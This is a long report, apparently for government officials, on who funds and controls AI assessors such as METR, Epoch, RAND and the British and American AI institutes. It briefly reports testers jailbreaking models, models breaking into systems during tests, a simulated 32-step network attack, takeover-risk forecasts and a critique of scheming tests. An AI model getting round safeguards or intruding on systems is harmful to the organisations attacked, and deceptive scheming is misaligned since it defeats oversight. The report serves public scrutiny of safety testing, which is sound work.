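The trial is weaker evidence about AI today because it was small, it tested the tools of early 2025, and the developers already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. In February 2026, METR reported problems with a follow-up trial. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the study, which probably excluded the ones where AI helped most. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that its data could not reliably show by how much.

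METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026. The median respondents thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expressed doubts about the size of this effect.

METR has also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In November 2025, it calculated a worst case in which OpenAI's models would reach a 50% horizon of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and concluded that they would pose little risk of an AI takeover before then. By May, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast covered only OpenAI and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but exaggeration by METR can't explain the underestimate. An underestimate would suit a company that wanted its models to look safe, so officials should also check METR's reassurances for bias.

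### Whether evaluators end up serving the companies

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI argue that METR and similar groups help the companies they are supposed to check. The companies decide whether evaluators get early access, when, and on what terms. They can point to the partnership as a sign of responsibility while giving up very little. One critic wrote that insiders had told him they could not criticise the companies publicly without losing access. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but METR's description of how it handled redactions confirms a milder version of the problem.

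The critics also object that these tests put the burden of proof on the evaluator, since the company carries on unless the evaluator finds evidence that its model is dangerous. They think companies should have to show their work is safe before continuing, because experts disagree about how great the danger is. They add that a test can't protect anyone unless a law makes the company act on a bad result, and that time spent on evaluations could have gone into campaigning for such laws.

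Defenders of the evaluators reply that lawmakers need working tests before they can require them. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on advanced AI, and a government can write a testing requirement more easily if competent testers already exist. Defenders also point out that people move between regulators and banks because few others understand the business. They argue that critics should look for specific decisions an evaluator got wrong, instead of inferring bias from someone's former employer.

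METR's position is closer to its critics' than this debate suggests. It has never claimed that its early work provided meaningful oversight, and in 2024 it called for formal arrangements that would guarantee access. Its stated priority was to develop tests that governments or other auditors could also use. They disagree mainly about the effect of voluntary cooperation until such arrangements exist. METR thinks it produces useful evidence and helps prepare for rules, whereas its critics think it makes the absence of rules easier to accept.

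For an official trying to check an executive's claim, the criticism applies much more to METR's risk assessments than to its time horizon measurements. *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of them marked as partnerships with a company. The three with "no company involvement" are all evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. If the companies stopped cooperating, METR would struggle to learn much about unreleased models or risks inside the companies. It could still measure the time horizon of any model that the public can use, though its shortage of long tasks would be the main obstacle.

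## Donors concerned about AI risk

METR is one of many assessors that rely on donors who worry about AI risk. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away about $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A lot of this goes to global health and farm animal welfare, and a much smaller part to organisations that tell governments how capable AI is and how dangerous it might become.

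### Who receives the money

Four of these organisations come up often in official discussions of AI. The totals below add up the individual grants that Epoch AI, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) have published.

| Recipient | Grants | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 9 | $47.8 million | June 2022 to October 2026 |
| RAND, technology and security | 6 | $32 million | April 2023 to May 2025 |
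| RAND, biosecurity | 1 | $14 million | date not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 4 | $17.5 million | from 2023 or earlier |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 10 | $13 million | 2020 to February 2025 |

Epoch depends on Coefficient the most. Coefficient gave about 96% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount, and nearly half of that came in a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower, because Epoch also earns undisclosed fees from companies and receives small gifts that it doesn't list. Even so, Epoch would probably have to shrink a great deal if Coefficient stopped funding it.

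RAND is a much larger institution that gets most of its income from the US government, so Coefficient can supply only a small part of its budget. But Coefficient let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend its gifts, and he directed them to particular parts of RAND. He put the first $5.5 million into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). In August 2024, he gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024). That centre may depend on Coefficient far more than RAND as a whole does.

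The records for the Forecasting Research Institute and GovAI give no total budgets, so readers can't work out Coefficient's share of either.

Coefficient attached few conditions to most of this money. Only about 7% of its funding for Epoch had a stated use, such as a public tracker of data centres or, in March 2025, $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. The Forecasting Research Institute received $10.1 million in general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. General support helps independence because it leaves the recipient free to choose its projects. But it also pays salaries and rent, so losing it would hurt more than losing funding for a single project.

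### Why Coefficient pays for assessments

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise in AI before governments are ready to regulate. Companies can't do this on their own, he said, because "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He described the original reasoning as a bet on something unlikely that would have enormous consequences. In Coefficient's invitation to researchers who want to test AI models, Open Philanthropy wrote that outside evaluators already face "significant access constraints" and that tighter security would make access harder to get.

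These reasons match what evaluators have reported, such as SecureBio's four days with Astra. Coefficient wants governments to have good evidence, but it also has a view about what they should worry about. When Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $6.3 million, it wanted forecasting to "improve public policy and reduce existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

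### The links to Anthropic

Moskovitz was among the investors in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The value of that investment depends on Anthropic's success, which depends partly on how capable people think its models are. If he has committed the shares to charity, a rise in their price would benefit the organisations he supports rather than add to his own fortune.

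The closest personal link between the donors and the companies being assessed is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the main donor for outside assessment. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to share a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models.

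Karnofsky has been open about the conflict. Before he joined Anthropic, he announced his move from Open Philanthropy to a foreign policy think tank in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He wrote that the new job gave him no authority over grants, and that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also expected the policies he favoured to lower, if anything, the value of the shares he was exposed to. Anthropic's critics dispute this last point, arguing that strict rules protect large companies, which can afford to comply, from smaller rivals.

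According to Open Philanthropy, Coefficient's written policy requires anyone who investigates grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might create a conflict of interest, and to update the list at least once a year. Lawyers decide what the person must do about each serious conflict, which can include telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or stepping aside completely. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list.

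These rules are reasonable, but outsiders can't see the lists or learn how often anyone recuses themselves. The rules are also designed for employees, and the published summary contains no separate rule for the investments of Moskovitz and Tuna, who supply most of the money.

The tie to Anthropic may soon become stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI have been planning to sell shares to the public, and Smith described Coefficient as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and a likely channel for the donations that follow. Berger replied that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if newly rich Anthropic employees supply a large part of its budget, assessors that depend on its grants will indirectly depend on Anthropic's success. An assessor that refuses gifts from AI companies' employees, as METR does, would have to decide whether that rule covers grants those employees helped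 fund through Coefficient.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and has also funded assessors. He gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, gave Epoch another $646,000 in 2026. GovAI received $756,000 from him through the same fund in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, which copies the fund's records. These sums are small compared with Coefficient's. But Tallinn gains as an investor when people believe that AI is very capable, and since he worries about AI risk, he probably believes this himself.

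### RAND and the executive order

The gifts to RAND became a political issue in 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and to share their safety test results. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting. It noted that the reporting requirements were close to Open Philanthropy's own priorities, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. The grant records support that figure, as the April gift of $5.5 million and a second gift of $10.5 million, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), add up to $16 million.

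The second gift dates from the same month as the order, so it can't have paid for much of the drafting, but the first could have. Neither gift shows that Open Philanthropy asked for the reporting requirements. Matheny had worked on technology and security in the White House before he ran RAND, and Open Philanthropy cited this record as a reason for its support. He might well have favoured the same rules without the money. A donor who funds people whose judgement it already trusts doesn't need to tell them what to recommend, but the money can still matter because it gives them more staff and more time with officials than people who disagree with them have.

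On 14 December, leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency setting up an American institute for AI safety. They were concerned about how the agency would choose outside organisations for research funding, and press reports linked the letter to a planned partnership with RAND. They also complained that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from other experts.

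This complaint is more useful to an official than the question of who wrote which clause. If the same donors support the researchers, their reviewers and the think tank that summarises the work, none of them has much reason to look for mistakes in their shared assumptions. The agency could have answered the committee by publishing its criteria and letting anyone apply. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting requirements no longer apply.

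### The accusation that donors steer policy

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into writing rules that would hurt start-ups. In March 2026, he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release new models or sell advanced chips. He allowed that its motives might be ideological rather than anti-competitive, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site.

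Others have criticized the donors. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt listed hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI, or a halt to it, and traced much of their money to a few people, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. She put their combined spending at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor, according to Fortune (2025). *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, goes further and describes a political machine that serves the Democrats. Its main evidence is that 99.8% of the donors' political gifts went to that party. Those gifts may explain why Republicans distrust the donors, but they don't show that anyone changed a measurement.

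The charge also comes from people who aren't seeking less regulation. Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit AI systems, argued in 2023 that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could entrench the leading companies by pushing for government licences. She said only a few companies would be able to comply.

Jack Clark of Anthropic called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims, and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Open Philanthropy denied spreading science-fiction doom. Epoch says that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, that its staff disagree about whether AI progress is good, and that it cares about being able to publish what it believes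 "independently of who funded the research".

Sacks has reasons to prefer light regulation, and the donors would deny steering anyone whether or not they did, so neither side's statements settle much. Coefficient publishes most of its grants, so the dispute is over whether the money determines what the recipients conclude. Officials can test that claim against what the recipients have published.

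### What the funded assessments found

Donors who fear advanced AI probably expect fast progress, the early arrival of human-level AI and real danger from current models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that her median estimate for the arrival of AI that would transform the world was about 2040. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith first estimated the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems seeking power by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. If donors' views influence the assessments they fund, those assessments should lean towards similar estimates.

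RAND has published on one of the donors' main worries, that AI could help people make biological weapons. In a 2024 experiment, Christopher Mouton and colleagues had teams plan a fictional biological attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that newer models do increase the risk. Because Matheny controlled how RAND spent the gifts, the grant records don't show whether they paid for either piece of work.

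The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the most direct questions. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Coefficient later gave the institute $1.07 million over two years to create a panel of AI experts. The institute asked the panel about general AI in spring 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

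The condition matters when an official quotes the 2050 figure, because an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, half of it before 2050, gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's definition was also demanding, since AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An executive who predicts human-level AI by 2028 may be using a less demanding definition.

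| Assessment | What worried donors would expect | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | fast progress | task length doubling every few months |
| METR's 2025 developer trial | AI speeds up programmers | work took 19% longer |
| Epoch's test of o3 | a high score | about 10%, against OpenAI's 25% |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | chatbots help to plan attacks | no significant difference |
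| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | newer models add to the danger | they do |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | a substantial risk of extinction | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | human-level AI soon | 2050, if before 2100 |

Five of the seven results run against the expectation of fast progress and great danger. The seven are well-known results, not a random sample, and the table can't include anything the organisations chose not to publish. METR also has several donors who don't fund Epoch or RAND. But if donors' money reliably produced alarming findings, the institute they pay to forecast AI would be unlikely to keep publishing numbers that make their fears look exaggerated.

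The institute's forecasts have also underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the error one would expect if donors' worries had influenced them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The later expert panel thought it as likely as not that AI would solve 75% of FrontierMath's main set of problems, Tiers 1–3, by 2030. By September 2026, Astra had solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4, though scores had risen after Epoch corrected errors in the benchmark. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

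An official who adjusted donor-funded forecasts downwards, assuming they exaggerate, would therefore have made them less accurate. The panel may still be right about 2050, since AI could master every benchmark and remain unreliable at much of what professionals do. But it would be a mistake to treat the panel's late date as a neutral correction to the executives' early ones, because the forecasters have tended to be too cautious on the questions that can now be checked.

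### Influence over questions and people

The results are much weaker evidence against another kind of influence. Donors can choose which questions researchers study without influencing the answers. Suppose that AI is improving quickly at ten abilities and slowly at ten others. If donors pay honest researchers for one report on each of eight fast ones and two slow ones, an official who reads all ten reports will see rapid progress in 80% of them. Every report could be accurate, even though AI is improving quickly at only 50% of the abilities.

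Coefficient's funding follows this pattern to some degree. Its AI grants are listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and its call for evaluation projects concerns the dangers of very capable models. A study of whether hiring software discriminates against older workers would fit that heading less easily. The study of system cards found that evaluators' funding is concentrated, which suggests that a few such donors can have a large effect on what anyone measures.

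Some people in this community would also like evaluators to be selective about what they tell governments. One reader of *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, a campaigner's attack on evaluators, replied that it could be more cooperative "to selectively share information that increases wakeup", meaning alarm about AI, than to share unbiased information. The reader doubted that telling outsiders a model can't yet cause a catastrophe helps them. This is one forum comment, and METR's developer trial shows that evaluators don't always behave this way, but the comment does show that the temptation exists. Selective sharing would affect which results an organisation publicises more than it would affect the numbers themselves.

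Coefficient's clearest influence is on who enters the field. GovAI used a $2.5 million grant partly to build what Open Philanthropy called a "talent pipeline" for AI governance research, and RAND used its gifts partly for the training programme in technology policy. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also paying, through the Horizon Institute, for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Berger told Smith that the experts philanthropy supports now are the kinds of people regulators could hire later.

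This helps governments, which have few people who understand the technology and struggle to keep them. Nobody has to ask applicants to share the donors' concerns, because people who already do are more likely to apply. But a government that hires from such programmes to check an assessment may get a reviewer who learned the subject from the same teachers as the assessor and has the same blind spots. Officials can reduce this risk by also asking someone who came to AI another way, such as an economist or an engineer from a different industry, to review the report.

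## The British and American government institutes

Governments can avoid depending on donors or company fees by paying for assessments themselves. Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test advanced AI models in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. That year the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

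Both institutes are publicly funded, so neither loses a client when it reports a bad result. But both need companies to hand over unreleased models, both hire from those companies, and both work for politicians who have their own plans for AI.

### Who pays and who is in charge

The British institute spends far more than the American centre, about £66 million a year against $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British budget at almost six times the American one. The figures differ because Transformer, a publication about AI policy, counted a government loan that raises the centre's funds to about $15 million this year. Transformer disclosed in the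 article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds Epoch AI and others, so it may favour more spending on AI testing.

In October 2026, the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The pledge followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Governments spend more on testing when AI looks dangerous, so the institute has some incentive to find AI dangerous. Donors' grants create a similar incentive for private evaluators.

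The British institute can't approve or ban a model. It answers to ministers, who moved it to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet in July 2026, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. That office also houses a taskforce that directs the government's AI strategy and promotes AI use across the public sector. Being close to the prime minister gives the institute's findings a better chance of influencing policy, but an unwelcome finding about a popular product could embarrass colleagues who want civil servants to use it.

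Parliament has less control over the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, complained that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date during a recess, when members would be away. The delay may just reflect a busy summer, but MPs can't question the institute about its independence without a meeting.

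The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. No law establishes the centre or sets out its duties. Congress controls its budget, but the administration can rename it, change its mission or replace its director at will, and has done all three since 2025.

### Access by agreement

Companies give both institutes access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that let the American institute test their new models before and after release. The institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs at about the same time to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to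 let US government test AI models*.

The British institute has similar arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft signed one in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

Government testers can get better access than most private evaluators. NIST reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

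The announcement doesn't specify whether a company can object to publication. It also sets no minimum number of days for a test, so an official can't tell whether the centre usually gets three weeks with a model or four days, as SecureBio did with Astra.

The British institute publishes its own research and shares the weaknesses it finds in a model with the developer, which tries to fix them. Companies also report some of the institutes' findings in their system cards. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models, both listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The centre has under a third of the British institute's staff and may have found less. But companies decide what goes into their system cards, and the centre may have reported weaknesses that it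 wanted to keep secret, so the cards are a poor measure of how good each institute is.

### The first joint test

The two institutes published their first joint evaluation in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. They compared it with its previous version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

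The model completed 90% of cybersecurity tasks that don't require expertise, more than its older version or GPT-4o did, and 36% of apprentice-level tasks. It did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, but beat them on some when it could use specialised software. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

One part of the test is relevant to claims that AI is speeding up its own development. The institutes gave the model problems that people face when they try to make an AI model better or faster, and it outperformed the comparison models. But they warned that the comparisons were meant only to show relative improvement. An official could conclude that the new model was better at this kind of work than the models it was compared with, but not that it could replace an engineer.

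Anthropic supplied the model, and the institutes ran the tests. The published results included good scores for capability and a plain failure of the safeguards, so there is little sign that Anthropic kept bad news out. However, Anthropic had already released the model to the public in October. If the institutes had found something serious before then, only Anthropic could have delayed the release.

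### A simulated attack on a network

By 2026, the British institute was testing whether models could carry out a long cyberattack from beginning to end, using a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network that it had built. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

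Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later round in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per round are too few to show that the success rate doubled within months. If the true rate had stayed the same, two rounds with nine successes in total would still differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the first round's success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

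The evidence that the model could complete the attack at all is much stronger. A model can't finish 32 steps by luck, so even one complete run shows that it can do so under the test conditions. But a real company may have staff and software that detect an intruder early, so officials shouldn't treat 6 out of 10 as the chance that Mythos would break into a bank.

The institute designed the exercise, so Anthropic couldn't choose tasks that suited its model, but Anthropic did decide whether and when the institute got access to it. The result supported the company's account of Mythos, which helped both its reputation and its case for caution. An official should still give the result considerable weight as a check on that account, because the institute takes no fees from Anthropic and counted the completed runs itself.

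It is also a fairly separate source of evidence on how fast AI is improving, since it doesn't use METR's tasks. But the institute also publishes analyses of METR's time-horizon data, so an official needs to check whether a British figure relies on that data.

### What happens when a company declines

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

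The British institute couldn't compel Anthropic to cooperate, and Anthropic released the model to customers without British tests. It was the latest version of the model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments in the spring, so British officials lost independent evidence where they most needed it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, since American testers had access.

In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

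An American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the British having tested Astra before its release. In June a minister told the House of Lords that they had also had early access to Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either the policy was newer than the official claimed, or the Americans had finished with those models first.

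In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident access would continue, but acknowledged that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

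Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so its institute depends on foreign companies and on the government that regulates them. Doubling the institute's budget would not end either dependence. A law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would reduce its dependence on the companies, though they might leave the British market or obey Washington instead.

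The British government also wants other things from the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models to support new British work on biological threats, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits don't go to the AI Security Institute, and they probably cost the companies less than their listed value. But accepting a gift of this size gives the government a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the companies.

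### Staff from the companies

The British institute's roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the American centre, once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. He later founded the research organisation from which METR split off.

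As at METR, such careers bring both expertise and shared assumptions. Because of Christiano's link to METR, officials should not treat agreement between CAISI and METR as coming from two entirely separate sources. However, no public evidence shows that his past, or Irving's, has changed a result.

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director of the American centre. He had given up his shares in Anthropic to take the job. The White House forced him out four days later, and the Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his links to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen restrictions on the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

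Burns had already removed the financial conflict by giving up his shares. Officials may still have worried that he would favour his old employer, but they also had reason to dislike anyone from a company they were fighting. The centre kept Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, so if the White House had a general rule about former company staff, it didn't apply it to everyone.

Movement in the other direction has caused concern in Britain. In September 2026, Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, questioned the government about Matt Clifford, who was keeping his post as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. She asked which conflicts of interest are too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. ARIA is separate from the AI Security Institute, but her questions would apply there too.

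### The outside evaluator that Meta bought into

In February 2025, the American institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. Scale mainly sells training data to AI developers. Its research arm and the institute would design the tests together, which might cover mathematics, reasoning and programming. Developers could have their models tested once and then choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

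Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow, expensive and unlikely to meet demand. The institute's small budget makes this a reasonable argument. But Scale sold data to the industry it would be assessing, and the rule on sharing favoured the developers. If ten companies took a test and only the five with the best scores shared them, the government would see an average above the true one, even if Scale scored every model correctly.

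Four months later, in June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's founder left to lead Meta's AI work. This created a larger problem, because an AI developer now owned nearly half of a company that the government had just approved as an independent tester. Meta's rivals would have had good reason to refuse to show Scale their unreleased models.

It is unclear whether any developer used the scheme. Scale promised further details "in the coming weeks", but the centre's May 2026 account of its work with industry doesn't mention Scale, and the government doesn't seem to have announced that the agreement ended. Scale's public description of the terms has no provision for a change of owner. A government that approves outside evaluators could avoid this problem by making its approval lapse automatically when a developer buys a large stake in the evaluator.

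### A new mission for the American centre

The Trump administration changed the American institute's name and mission in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware. The renamed institute kept testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also took on the job of assessing foreign AI systems and America's position in the AI competition.

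Its public reports soon reflected the new task. In late 2024, the institute had published evaluations of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, the renamed centre published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with several American ones. When the centre used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed American AI dominating. The centre later published an assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.

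American models appeared in the DeepSeek report mainly as a standard for comparison, so it revealed much less about their weaknesses. Politics is a plausible reason, but a practical one is that anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them without asking the company, as METR has also done. Other researchers can therefore repeat the centre's tests, so officials don't have to take its word for the 94% figure.

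The reports are less useful for checking claims by American executives. The finding that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak can help a government decide which software to buy, but it provides no evidence on whether Amodei is right that progress has become drastically faster.

The centre stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to halt them while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times. They had also told it to remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued testing internally.

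Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed report on how a model finds security flaws could help attackers, and a security agency might reasonably want to fix the flaws first. But the centre could have removed those details and still published the model's overall results. Secrecy also extended beyond test results. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

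The centre's findings also seem to have had little influence inside government. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before the administration restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable, but Transformer found that the decision came mainly from a contest among the president's advisers. If so, American officials made little use of an unusually well-placed check on Anthropic's claims.

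Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns as director, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST took over temporarily, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. By then, officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press.

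Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an institute close to the president would have more influence and less freedom to contradict him. The president has also given one official much of the authority over AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, and in November he also became interim head of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). That office had told the centre to stop publishing and asked companies to withhold models from the British.

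No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but officials outside the American government can't rule it out because there are no new reports to compare with other testers' work. For now, the British institute is a more useful check than the American one, even though it has less reliable access to American models.

OpenAI has asked for a stronger American centre with more money and responsibilities. It may sincerely want good government testing, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer the centre, because companies have worked with its staff for years, whereas security agencies might declare a model too risky and delay its release. OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the centre is independent or that industry has captured it.

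Congress could protect the centre from some of this pressure. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and authorise up to $20 million a year for it. That would make the centre harder to abolish or sideline, but the bill alone wouldn't oblige companies to provide their models. An earlier draft of another bill would have authorised $100 million and had the centre license private auditors.

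### The British criticism of tests for scheming

The best evidence of the British institute's independence is a paper it published in July 2025 criticizing tests for scheming, which look for signs that a model secretly pursues goals its users don't want. The institute's researchers wrote that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerated what their results meant. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they compared the field with 1970s research that claimed, on weak evidence, that chimpanzees had learned sign language.

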